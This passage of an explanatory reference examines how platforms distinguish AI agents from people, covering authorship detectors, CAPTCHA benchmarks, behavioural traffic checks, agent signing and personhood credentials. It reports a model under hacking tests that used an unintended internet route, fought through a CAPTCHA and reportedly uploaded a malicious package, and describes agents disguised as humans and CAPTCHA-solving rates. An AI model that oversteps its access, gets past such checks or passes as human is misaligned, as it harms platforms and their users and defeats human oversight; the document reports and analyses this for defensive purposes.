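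Ghaleb's detector reached an F1 of 0.89, averaged over agents and people, on samples balanced between the two. It scored 0.85 using only the title and description, and 0.65 using only the code. Coding agents seem easier to recognise from how they describe a change than from the code itself.

The detector could have learned to recognise projects instead of authors, because AIDev took its human examples from more popular repositories. Ghaleb therefore restricted the test to 810 repositories containing both human and agent pull requests, and evaluated the detector on repositories absent from its training data. The text-only version still scored 0.81, so most of its ability seems to come from recognising authorship.

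Some of the human examples were mislabelled. AIDev had classified them by submitting account, but 334 of the 6,618 (5.0%) contained an explicit sign of AI help, such as a line naming the tool. The true share is probably higher. Among the pull requests that the detector rated at least 90% likely to be an agent's, 39.1% contained such a disclosure, even though Ghaleb had hidden the disclosures from the detector. This suggests that it was detecting real signs of agent work, and that some of the other high-scoring pull requests were undisclosed agent work. Ghaleb read the 40 with the highest scores and found disclosures in 14, a style typical of agents in 16 more, and inconclusive evidence in the remaining 10.

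### Why a good detector can flag mostly people

A test on equal numbers of agents and people does not show how a detector will perform where agents are rare. On a hypothetical platform with 1,000,000 accounts, 1% of them agents, a detector that catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people would flag 9,000 agents and 9,900 people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
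| Agents | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| People | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| All accounts | 18,900 | 981,100 | 1,000,000 |

The detector wrongly flags only one person in a hundred, but there are 99 people for every agent, so more than half of the flagged accounts belong to people. Its precision is 9,000 ÷ 18,900, or about 48%.

The same detector would have a precision of 99% and an F1 for agents of 0.94 on a test set containing equal numbers of agents and people. Its F1 on this platform is 0.62 only because the mix of accounts is different. If agents made up 10% of the platform's accounts, the detector would flag 90,000 agents and 9,000 people, and about 91% of its flags would be correct.

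In the example, 99% of accounts were human before the detector ran. An unflagged account is now even more likely to be human, since only about one in a thousand is an agent. But the detector missed 1,000 of the 10,000 agents, and those may still be enough to decide a close vote.

In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether several detectors could tell agents' commits from human ones in a realistic mix. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 repositories, dating from before AI coding assistants arrived up to August 2026. They hid the agents' signatures and tested the detectors on repositories that were new to them. Agents had made 5.9% of the commits in the main test.

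The best detector ranked commits fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.86. This means it would score a random agent commit above a random human one about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when it had to decide which commits to flag, it missed about half of the agents' commits (recall 0.497), and about two-thirds of the commits it flagged counted as human (precision 0.332).

Those figures give an F1 of about 0.40 for agents. The average of the F1 scores for agents and people, weighted by group size, is 0.919, because most commits are human and the detector labels most of those correctly. A platform could truthfully advertise the higher score even if people had made most of the commits it labeled as agent commits.

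This helps explain why Ghaleb's results were more optimistic. On a balanced sample, the detectors that Horikawa and colleagues tested scored up to 0.780 on the averaged measure, close to the 0.769 they cite for Ghaleb's detector using only commit messages. Ghaleb had more text in whole pull requests, but much of the apparent gap between the studies comes from differences in the share of agents in the test samples.

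Raising the threshold for flagging did not solve the problem. When Horikawa and colleagues took the 1% of commits that one detector ranked as most suspicious, agents had made 31.6% of them, and these were about 5% of all agent commits. A general-purpose language model, GPT-6 Sol, ranked commits about as well as that detector and no better than the best specialised detectors.

The detectors also relied heavily on commit message length. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a human message in the same period. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same repository and month, one detector's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, close to guessing. Human messages have been getting longer, so this difference may shrink even if no one tries to avoid detection.

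New agents are even harder to detect. A detector trained without Claude Code examples, and with its threshold set on other agents, found only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. The AUC of an unchanged detector for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August. The dip may have occurred because fewer commits in that period carried the standard text from Copilot's pull requests.

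The same long-running test reproduced the base-rate effect with real data for Claude Code. As the agent's share of the tested commits rose from 0.3% to 10.8%, the detector's precision rose from 0.028 to 0.320. This happened because more of the commits were the agent's, so the detector's flags were more likely to be right by chance. The detector had not improved much at finding those commits, and it never caught more than 9.1% of them in any month.

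Horikawa and colleagues counted a commit as human if it carried no known sign of an agent, so some apparent false alarms may have been undisclosed agent work. They also tested agents whose signatures they had hidden, but operators who choose not to disclose might use agents differently. A platform judging an account may do better than a researcher looking at one commit, because it can combine hundreds of actions with technical information about the account's browsing sessions, which the next section covers. The platform still needs to measure its errors on a sample with a realistic share of agents.

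### What a platform can fairly do with a flag

If the hypothetical platform banned every flagged account, it would remove 9,900 people along with 9,000 agents. A detector that treats long, tidy writing as a sign of automation will also keep flagging people who write that way, so running it again next month would not even out the errors.

Asking flagged accounts to pass a further check, as Reddit does, is much better than banning them. If 95% of the wrongly flagged people complete the check, the platform would restrict 495 people instead of 9,900. How many agents it would stop depends on the check, because an agent's owner may be available to provide a fingerprint.

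The remaining errors can be serious for the people affected. PPC Land describes a Reddit user who lost her Instagram account after being wrongly flagged as automated. She submitted videos of herself but did not get the account back, and found no human to appeal to. Other Reddit users worried about handing over biometric or identity data to recover an account. Platforms that sanction people on a detector's evidence should therefore offer more than one way to prove they are human, and have a person decide appeals.

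Reddit also plans to use reports from users, including informal comments that accuse an account of being a bot. Users may notice oddities that software misses, but they may also report someone for holding views they dislike. PPC Land notes that Huffman's post gave no specific safeguards against such reports.

Even an informed person cannot always tell whether AI produced a contribution. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said that AI had provided only autocompletion, and the commits carried no agent signature. The maintainer was entitled to refuse such a large change whoever wrote it, but the available evidence could not show that the contributor was lying.

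Weak evidence can justify mild, reversible measures. A platform can send a suspicious contribution to a reviewer, delay its effect, or leave a vote out of a count until the account passes a check. Wrongly discounting one vote does little harm to that person, but discounting many votes from the same group could distort the result. Bans and public accusations need stronger evidence, such as a confirmed network of accounts under one operator. For detecting unfamiliar agents, Ghaleb similarly recommends using flags to send work for review, not to settle who wrote it.

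### Labels as disclosure by honest operators

Labels work much better as disclosure by honest operators. Claude Code, by default, adds a line to its commits naming Claude as co-author. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) used that line to identify 7,786,771 commits by 185,517 authors over 13 months. Most of those people probably left the default on without ever deciding whether to disclose.

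A default is easy to change, however. Horikawa and colleagues note that Claude Code and Cursor, another coding agent, let users change or remove the agent's attribution, and that Microsoft's code editor changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases. A fall in labelled commits could therefore mean either that people are using agents less or that a vendor has changed a setting.

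Detection does not fully make up for missing disclosure. In a separate test, Ghaleb measured how well a detector could identify which agent had written a pull request. Its F1 for Claude Code was 0.717 with the agent's markers in place and 0.446 without them. Removing the markers made almost no difference for Codex, so an operator's cooperation matters far more for some agents than for others.

Horikawa and colleagues recommend recording an agent's involvement when it makes the commit, in signed data that survives later editing and merging. Projects that need this information could require disclosure and check for it automatically. The check can confirm that a declaration is present, but not that a declaration of no AI use is true. It is mainly useful for catching honest omissions, like the inherited credentials in the formalisation project, before they enter the permanent record.

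Honest operators have a reason to stop labelling their agents if the label leads to automatic rejection while unlabelled agents get through. Reddit's policy partly avoids this problem by letting registered bots stay and aiming its checks at unregistered ones. A project can do the same by reviewing labelled contributions on their merits and penalising only false declarations.

Some uses do require excluding agents, such as a vote meant only for people. A platform can remove labelled accounts from that count with little risk of error, provided it handles cases like the moderator with a script. It should describe the remaining votes as coming from accounts it does not know to be automated. Calling them human votes would require more evidence about each account, because a missing label does not show that a person cast the vote.

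## Can CAPTCHAs and traffic checks still separate people from agents?

A platform that cannot rely on labels can set its visitors a puzzle, or examine their browser, device and the way they move around the page. Neither method is now enough to establish that a visitor is human. The best models of early 2026 solved most ordinary CAPTCHA puzzles in published tests. Behaviour still reveals many agents, but the evidence comes from small trials and from companies that sell detection software, and several of those companies do not report how often they mistake a person for a machine.

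### From puzzles to scores

The search engine AltaVista used the first CAPTCHA in 1997 to stop bots from submitting spam links. Spam fell by 95%, according to United Nations University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI*. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University formalised the idea in 2000 and named it CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". For some years, users had to read distorted letters.

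*Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the premise as economic, meaning that the test should be easy for a person but expensive to pass with a program. The task therefore never had to be impossible for software. Someone opening one account loses a few seconds, while someone opening 100,000 accounts has to pay for 100,000 solutions.

Software learned to solve each type of CAPTCHA in turn. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, recount how neural networks came to read warped text better than people, so sites asked visitors to pick out objects in photographs, and later to play small logic games. By 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich had software that solved Google's image puzzles every time. People also failed harder puzzles more often. United Nations University cites a 2018 study in which people failed 8.66% of text CAPTCHAs on the first try, and nearly 30% when capital letters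 mattered.

Many sites now score a visit before deciding whether to show a puzzle. A script on the page collects the visitor's network address, browser and device details such as screen size and graphics hardware, and behaviour such as pointer movement and typing rhythm. Google says its reCAPTCHA v3 also considers browsing history, according to *Proof of Human* by Roundtable, which sells a rival check. The service turns these signals into a score, and if the score is low, the site might block the visitor, send a code to their phone or set a puzzle.

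In one mode of hCaptcha, a widely used service, visitors see a puzzle only when the system can't classify them confidently or flags them as possible bots. An agent that looks ordinary enough may never have to solve one. The pass rates below therefore cover only the puzzles, which are one part of the defence.

### What the benchmarks found

*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested people and agents on 225 puzzles of 20 types. People solved 93.3%, while the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40.0%.

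Two other tests from that period used CAPTCHAs found on real websites. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested three general-purpose models on the demonstration page for Google's reCAPTCHA v2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. In *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a specialised system called Halligan and tested it on 26 types of CAPTCHA, chosen partly for their popularity. It solved 1,577 of 2,600 puzzles, and 280 of its 1,023 failures were near misses.

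These scores are out of date. Liu and colleagues, several of whom had built Open CaptchaWorld, tested newer models on current puzzle types. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle of one type, and models solved 80–90% of "Bingo" puzzles, a more complex logic type from the older benchmark. The group then designed 27 new types. People solved 98.8% of the new puzzles, taking 31 seconds on average, while GPT-5.2, the best of six models, solved 5.9%.

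*HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"), by Song, Su and colleagues (2026), tested eight models on ten types of puzzle in a simulated web environment. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0% when only the final answer counted. In a second test, where the agent's clicks and drags also had to fit the way the puzzle is meant to be solved, the best score was 45.0%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Test | Date | Puzzles | People | Best AI result |
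|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 2025 | 225, of 20 types | 93.3% | 40.0% |
| Roundtable | 2025 | reCAPTCHA v2, 75 trials | no score | 60% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 2025 | 2,600, of 26 types | no score | 60.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, new types | February 2026 | 519, of 27 types | 98.8% | 5.9% |
| Song and colleagues, answer only | June 2026 | 10 types | no score | 90.0% |
| Song and colleagues, actions checked | June 2026 | 8 types | no score | 45.0% |

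### Why the scores differ so much

The lowest and highest scores in the table, 5.9% and 90.0%, come from tests published four months apart. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of puzzles, although the models also improved in that time. Liu and colleagues kept a new puzzle type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of a pilot set and people solved more than 90%. The other five models also failed these puzzles, so they were not hard only for Gemini 3 Flash. The result shows that designers could still find puzzles that separate people from agents in early 2026, but it is weak evidence about the puzzles that websites already use.

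In *MirrorCAPTCHA*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) identified the CAPTCHAs on 2,095 websites, sorted them into 18 categories, and weighted each category by how often an agent following links would meet it. A common, easy puzzle therefore affects the score more than a rare, hard one. A small model they trained for the task had a weighted pass rate 9.4% higher than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the runner-up. Tests of general-purpose models may therefore underestimate what a small specialised model can do.

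Retries also raise scores. Roundtable told each agent to stop after five puzzles and counted a trial as a success if the agent got through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of trials, although it solved only 47.1% of the simplest image grids, 21.2% of grids that replaced pictures after a click, and none of those that spread an object across several squares. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

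1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that solves a fifth of puzzles would get through 67% of the time if a site allowed five tries. Liu and colleagues argue that even a 50% pass rate is a critical failure for a security check, since one success is enough to get in. Limiting retries helps, but it also shuts out people who need a second try.

Some failures have little to do with recognising pictures. GPT-5 did badly in Roundtable's test largely because it deliberated until the puzzles timed out. Liu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 through three agent programs on a subset of their new puzzles, and its score ranged from zero to 4.4%. Song and colleagues found that clutter on the page lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 90.0% to 79.2%, and that it averaged 62.0% on harder versions of five puzzle types. It also did much better at picking images in a category (98%) than at clicking icons in order (55.5%).

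The human pass rate matters as much as the agents' pass rate, because a website needs both to estimate how likely it is that a visitor who passes is a person. If 100 of 1,000 visitors are agents, and people pass 93.3% of the time, as in Open CaptchaWorld, then an agent pass rate of 40% means that about 4.5% of the visitors who get through are agents. If agents pass 90% of the time, their share is 9.7%, almost the same as the 10% before the test, and the puzzle blocks about 60 people and 10 agents.

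None of these benchmarks includes the models released in autumn 2026. The most telling public evidence on models stronger than those in the table is an incident Anthropic described in September. The company was testing the hacking ability of Mythos 5, a restricted-access model, and had unintentionally left it a route to the internet. The model tried to register an account on PyPI, a public library of software packages, and met a CAPTCHA. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a description of the model going over the same simple images repeatedly until the test expired. *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the CAPTCHA took up hundreds of pages of a 1,022-page transcript.

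Сизов also reports that Mythos 5 did upload its malicious package to the public library, though it needed a great deal of effort to get past the CAPTCHA. News stories such as Capelouto's *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (2026) treated the episode as a rare win for CAPTCHAs, and it does show that a model can be excellent at hacking but poor at a children's matching game.

### What a puzzle is still good for

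CAPTCHA companies have two replies to results like these. The first is that they keep changing the tests. hCaptcha says its challenges "evolve in lockstep" with AI, according to United Nations University. An operator can withdraw a type of puzzle once software starts solving it, whereas the puzzles in a benchmark are fixed. Changing the tests also keeps automation expensive, which was the original purpose of CAPTCHAs.

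The cost of automated solving depends heavily on which model an attacker uses. On Liu and colleagues' new puzzles, GPT-5.2 solved 5.9% at a cost of about $3,122, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 3.2% for $6.50. If Gemini 3 Flash attempted all 519 puzzles, that is about 17 solutions at roughly 40 cents each. At that rate, 100,000 fake votes would cost about $40,000, but the cost of faking a single approval of a payment or a code change would be negligible. Raising the cost of automation can therefore protect signals that depend on many entries, such as ratings and polls, but does very little for signals where one false entry is enough.

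The second reply is that a puzzle supplies evidence even when the visitor solves it. Agrawal, Rmus and Hardy argue in *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* that AI systems reach the same answers as people by measurably different processes. They work at Roundtable, which sells software that looks for such differences, but the results of Song and colleagues suggest the same. On the eight puzzle types used in both of Song and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.0% when only its answers counted and 23.8% when its actions counted too. The stricter test has no human score, though, so it is hard to know how many people would also have failed.

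CAPTCHAs also stop some agents because the agents don't try to solve them. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* notes that many refuse to attempt the puzzles, but that most could easily solve them when they did try. When an agent refuses, the CAPTCHA works like a "no agents" sign. That is useful as long as developers choose to build agents that respect it, but a site can't tell from the outside how many agents do.

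### The people who fail

CAPTCHAs shut out some people with disabilities. A blind visitor has to use an audio version instead of an image grid. In a 2010 study that United Nations University cites, audio tests took 28.4 seconds on average, against 9.8 for visual ones, and as many as half of users gave up. Those figures are old, but the problems remain. Someone with a tremor may struggle to drag a slider in time, and someone with dyslexia may struggle with the instructions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that tests like theirs can burden disabled people disproportionately and suggest offering alternatives.

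When a check blocks a real person, a shop loses a sale. Blocking people from a public consultation or vote skews the result, because those excluded are not a random sample. For example, a transport authority that puts an image puzzle in front of a survey about accessible buses will hear less from blind passengers.

Invisible checks spare most visitors this trouble but collect a good deal of information about people who have done nothing suspicious. France's data protection authority found that reCAPTCHA used excessive personal data for purposes beyond security. Apple's Private Access Tokens avoid some of this by letting a website confirm that a device is genuine without identifying its owner. People with older or custom-built machines may not have that option, and an agent working in its owner's browser is also on a genuine device. In June 2026 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites,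 said it was developing a protocol with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify to deal with bots without CAPTCHAs, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026). The group plans to submit it for standardisation.

### Recognising agents by what they do on the page

When an agent works in its owner's browser, the device and network address are the owner's too, which leaves behaviour as the main clue.

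*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with 56 students on a purpose-built website. Both groups booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. Each agent made about 1,000 visits, and the students made 546 in total. The researchers recorded 418 features of the browser and 50 of the visitor's behaviour, then trained a classifier to tell the agents from people and from one another. Browser features helped little when several agents used the same browser. Typing, scrolling and pointer movement separated all seven agents from the students. Cloudflare's bot detection caught one of the seven agents.

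The comparison somewhat favors the new classifier, which had learned from the same seven agents doing the same three tasks. Cloudflare has to deal with every visitor to a vast number of sites and may tolerate agents to avoid blocking customers. The human sample was also limited to 56 undergraduates, so the results don't show how the classifier would treat people who navigate by keyboard, dictate text or use a screen reader. These people may well move through a page differently from most students.

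Ordinary detectors miss agents partly because they sort visits only into human and bot. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary (2026) trained two such classifiers, with "bot" covering older kinds of automation. They mistook 39.1% and 34.5% of AI agents for people, respectively. New classifiers with "AI agent" as a third category identified every agent correctly in all 30 runs. That result comes from a controlled benchmark, and Choudhary acknowledges that the classifiers had detected a trace of the software that controls the browser, not a sign of how an agent reasons. The trace may disappear if developers change that software, even if they aren't trying to hide the agent.

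Roundtable's comparison of five invisible checks also favours behavioural signals. Roundtable ran 150 automated visits against each check, split equally between simple scripts, browser automation tools and AI agents. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%. Roundtable's own product came first, and the two services that relied mainly on device and network signals came last. The test did not measure how often each check flagged real people, so a check that flagged every visitor would have scored 100%.

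Traffic checks can also fail when a person and an agent share a session. Suppose Marta signs in to the procurement website and browses for ten minutes, and then her agent accepts the supplier's quote. If the site gives the whole visit a single score, that score could fall well within the human range because most of the typing and pointer movement is Marta's. To check whether a person accepted the quote, the site needs evidence from that moment, and even this would show only that somebody moved the pointer.

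### What security companies see in real traffic

Measurements from live websites come mostly from companies that sell protection against bots. These companies have data that academics lack, but they also have a commercial reason to make the threat look large and rival tools look weak. For example, *Measuring the AI-Driven Internet* (Edwards, 2026), a post on HUMAN Security's blog, reports that the company found automated traffic growing eight times faster than human traffic. But detection systems count traffic as automated only if it declares itself automated or matches a known pattern (Fortune, 2026). A rising count can therefore mean more bots or better detection, and agents that pass for people are counted as human.

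DataDome, another vendor, sent ten kinds of automated visitor to 21,491 popular websites. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 65.3% of the sites let all ten in. Some site owners may not have wanted to block them, since public pages have little to protect. The article also reports that AI requests to login pages rose eightfold in six months, which is more relevant to oversight.

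*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from the security company Cequence. In September 2026, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, new traffic appeared on a telecoms carrier's websites. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The activity included signing in, completing multi-factor authentication, reviewing bills and putting devices in shopping baskets, and all of it was labelled as coming from an ordinary desktop browser.

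Cequence identified the agent traffic by how quickly it adopted a browser update. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but about 98% of this traffic switched within 48 hours, as if one company were updating a fleet of browsers. This pattern was visible only in the traffic as a whole. A single visit would have looked like a customer logging in with the right password and a second factor. The customer may even have supplied the second factor by passing a code to the agent, so it would not show who looked at the bill or filled the basket.

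Cequence's system scored more than 270,000 transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier then let the traffic continue under monitoring. This makes sense for a business whose customers have presumably asked an agent to help them.

Cequence also saw the reverse, with attackers posing as a popular consumer agent. Over one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under that agent's name, about one and a half times the number of genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries in the same week. The marketplace visits all went to the sign-in page and returned errors. They came from attackers trying stolen passwords, so a site that admitted visitors based on the agent's name would have let the attackers in.

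Arkose Labs, which sells fraud prevention, reported that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions between July and September 2026 disclosed no verified identity. One example in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) is Muse, Meta's personal agent, which appears on networks as a Chrome browser. Another agent, Instinct, looked medium or high risk in 96.8% of its sessions because it used techniques common among criminals. Arkose linked neither agent to any attacks.

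The 97.7% figure relies on Arkose's own judgment of which sessions were legitimate, and it covers only the agents that Arkose recognised. Agents that it mistook for people are missing, and those are unlikely to have disclosed who they were, so the true share may be higher. The sample consists of Arkose's customers, who have more reason than most sites to worry about fraud.

Resemble AI's figures are much harder to use. In October the company launched a detector that, by its own account, caught at least 98.8% of agents built to hide their automation, while six widely used tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8%. Rijo (2026) points out in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* that Resemble published no sample size, no list of the agents and no rate of false alarms on people. Without the sample size, readers can't tell whether "at least 98.8%" reflects no misses in about 250 visits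 or a few misses in many thousands, since either could support the claim with 95% confidence. The missing false-alarm rate matters more because, on a site with few agents, even a 1% rate can mean that most flagged visitors are people, as the previous section showed.

Both Cequence and Arkose advise clients to worry less about whether a visitor is automated and more about what it is trying to do. This is good advice for a bank or a shop, which should accept an agent paying its owner's bill and block a person using a stolen password. But a survey firm or an election organiser needs to know whether a person is taking part. An agent that fills in a questionnaire for its owner would pass a check designed around fraud, although the survey needs the owner's own reaction.

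### How an agent can prove its name

A cooperating agent can remove much of the guesswork by identifying itself. hCaptcha argues on its blog that legitimate agents should do so clearly, and criticises companies whose agents use the same methods as criminals to avoid detection. Browsers already send a line of text, called the user agent, naming the software that makes the request, but anyone can put any name in it, as the attackers at the marketplace did.

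Web Bot Auth, an emerging scheme that Wang and colleagues describe, adds a cryptographic signature that is much harder to fake. In outline, it works like this:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.
2. When the agent visits a website, its software uses the private key to sign part of the request, such as the website's address and the time at which the signature expires.
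3. The website obtains the public key and checks the signature against the request it received.
4. If they match, the request came from software with access to the operator's private key.

If the maker of the consumer agent had signed all the agent's requests, the marketplace could have rejected every unsigned visit that used the agent's name. But the marketplace could not have learned from the signature which customer had sent the agent or what that customer had asked for. For that, it would also have needed something like the token described earlier, which identifies both the person and the agent.

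Signing is voluntary, so an unsigned visit could come from a person, from an agent whose maker has not adopted signing, or from an agent whose operator chooses not to disclose it. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 visitors were agents. If only 2.3% of agents sign, in line with Arkose's figure, removing the signed visits leaves about 98 agents among 998 visitors. An unsigned visitor then has a 9.8% chance of being an agent, compared with 10% for all visitors.

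Wider adoption would change that. If 95 of the 100 agents signed, only five would remain among 905 unsigned visitors, or about 0.6%. For that many to sign, websites would have to avoid penalising agents that do, as with bot labels. There is a separate legal dispute over whether a site may refuse an agent sent by its own customer. The last five agents would be the hardest to deal with, since their operators would have the most to gain from having them pass as people.

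## What does proof of personhood prove?

Checking agents' signatures identifies the agents that cooperate, but doesn't show whether any other visitor is a person or an agent. Proof of personhood gives people something they can show a service as evidence that they are people. A well-run system can establish that a real person is behind an account and has not opened many others, but not that the person was present when the account acted or made the choice it recorded. One company now lets people give the proof to their agents.

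*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out the proposal that later designs build on. An issuer, such as a government or a company, checks that someone is a person and has not enrolled with it before. The holder can then prove this to online services without revealing who they are. The design relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or forge strong cryptography, which Adler and colleagues thought was the case in 2024. To keep the second assumption true, issuers have to replace any cryptographic scheme that turns out to be weak.

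### From enrolment to an account

The proposal has two requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can trace what the holder does with it, even if the issuer and the services pool their records. Adler and colleagues leave the exact method open. In the version they sketch, Marta, the purchasing manager from earlier sections, would get and use a credential like this:

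1. The issuer checks that Marta is a person and has not enrolled with it before.
2. Her phone creates a pair of linked keys. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid holders, and the private key stays with her.
3. When a service asks for proof, her phone shows that she has a private key matching one of the public keys on the list, without showing which one.
4. Her phone also computes a code that is specific to her and to that service, and the service stores the code as her pseudonym.
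5. The credential expires after a set time, and she has to renew it.

The third step uses a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The service can check the calculation against the issuer's list but can't work out which key Marta used. Her privacy therefore depends on how many people are on the list. The service learns very little about her if the list has ten million names, but a good deal if it has forty.

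Anonymous proofs alone would not stop Marta from signing up twice, because two proofs from the same person look unrelated. The code in the fourth step, which cryptographers call a nullifier, solves this:

code = F(private key, name of the service)

The function F always gives the same code for the same inputs, and nobody can feasibly run it backwards to find the key. If Marta tries to open a second account with the same credential, the service receives the same code and can refuse. Another service has a different name, so it receives a code with no visible connection to the first. The zero-knowledge proof must also show that Marta computed the code from a key on the list. Otherwise she could invent a new code for each account.

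A service can also use the code to enforce a ban. If it blocks the code, Marta can't return with that credential, even though the service never learns her name.

### One person with three credentials

Suppose Marta wants to join a local discussion forum and sign an online petition. Three organisations issue personhood credentials where she lives: the tax office, a company that scans irises, and a community network whose members vouch for one another. Each gives her at most one credential, but none knows whether she has enrolled with the others, so she can hold three.

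The forum accepts all three kinds, and the petition site accepts only the tax office's. Marta uses her tax-office credential on both sites.

| Party | What it learns | What the credential doesn't reveal to it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax office | Marta has enrolled | Where she uses the credential, or whether she does |
| Iris company | Someone with this iris has enrolled | Where she uses the credential, or whether she does |
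| Vouching network | Which members vouched for Marta | Where she uses the credential, or whether she does |
| Forum | A tax-office holder has opened an account with code 7F3A | Her name, or whether she signed the petition |
| Petition site | A tax-office holder has signed with code C812 | Her name, or whether she uses the forum |

Marta can sign the petition only once, but she could open three forum accounts, one with each credential. The forum would receive three unrelated codes from three issuers. In general, the most accounts one person can open on a site is the sum of the limits set by the issuers it accepts. In *Clear Human Web*, Porcelli (2026) derives the same bound for a related design and notes that it holds only if every issuer is honest.

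Even if each person can get at most three credentials, cheats can still swing a close vote. Suppose 1,000 people vote in a forum poll and 100 of them vote with three accounts each. The forum counts 1,200 votes, and the cheats cast 25% of them despite being only 10% of the voters. If each cheat could get 100 credentials, they would cast about 92% of the votes, so the limit does protect a large poll from being swamped.

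Adler and colleagues accept this weakness because a single issuer would create other problems. Everyone would have to trust the same organisation or go without a credential, and a person who lost one could not turn to another issuer. To reduce the weakness, they suggest that issuers relying on the same identity card could check privately whether someone has already used it with another issuer. A service could also choose issuers that few people can use at once, such as two states that each require residence.

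The untraceability also has limits. The forum and the petition site can still recognise Marta from her network address, her browser, or an email address she gives to both. Porcelli adds that an issuer working with a site could compare when someone collects fresh proofs with when a visitor arrives. If only one person collected proofs that morning, the timing may identify them.

### What the mathematics can guarantee

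Adler and colleagues describe their requirements in words. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) formally defines requirements of this kind. Cryptographers often do this by describing an imaginary, perfectly trustworthy go-between that carries out the task and showing that a real protocol does as well without one. The paper defines such go-betweens for limiting fake identities, proving personhood and preventing a person's activities in different places from being linked, and gives efficient protocols that meet these definitions.

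Their framework adds a second kind of credential, the "verifiable relationship credential", which people issue to each other to record reputation and real-world dealings. An authority issues the personhood credential, which covers uniqueness and optional attributes such as age or employer. With both, a newcomer to the forum could prove that she is a distinct person and that several established people know her, without naming herself or them. This would help a community that cares about reputation, but it would not show who wrote her latest post.

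The cryptography applies only after the issuer has decided whom to enrol. If an issuer enrols someone twice, or enrols software, the resulting credentials still pass every cryptographic check. In Porcelli's design, such an issuer would let machines into every site that accepts it until the sites removed it from their lists of trusted issuers. The system's strength therefore depends on an administrative check that each applicant is a person and is not already enrolled.

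### Three ways to enrol each person once

Issuers can compare applicants' biometrics, rely on government documents, or ask enrolled people to vouch for newcomers. The table draws mainly on Adler and colleagues' discussion, but the ratings are original to this reference.

| | Body measurements | Government documents | Social vouching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Strong if the scanner and matching are accurate | Strong where a state issues one document per person | Weak, since one person can belong to several circles |
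| Privacy | Uses a feature that people can't replace after a leak | The issuer may see a legal identity | Can expose who knows whom |
| Exclusion | Nearly everyone has the feature, but they must reach a scanner | About 850 million people have no official ID | Hard on people with few connections |
| Central power | The operator of the scanners and matching system | The state, which can refuse or revoke documents | More spread out, though founding members have influence |

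An iris or fingerprint is the most direct evidence of uniqueness because the issuer can compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. That comparison needs a lasting record, though the issuer can encrypt it or split it up. The issuer also needs to trust the scanner, and it is hard for outsiders to confirm that a proprietary device has no hidden weakness. Accuracy may differ between demographic groups.

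Document-based proof of personhood relies mostly on identity checks a state has already made. Under European Union law, every member state must offer residents a digital wallet containing "person identification data", which must be unique within that state. Porcelli proposes that one registered issuer check this record and give the person's browser a fixed number of tokens for a set period. The issuer uses a blind signature, which lets it sign a token without seeing it. When the browser spends the token, the website can confirm that the signature is valid, but the issuer can't recognise the token as one it gave to Marta.

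Member states must provide the wallets by the end of December 2026, so this remains a design for now. Its uniqueness check also has a gap, because the issuer counts tokens per pseudonym and the current wallet concept lets a person delete a pseudonym and create another. Someone could collect a second allowance this way, though they would have to present their identity data again. Porcelli acknowledges that the design can't deliver its promised limit of one allowance per person until a wallet can enforce it.

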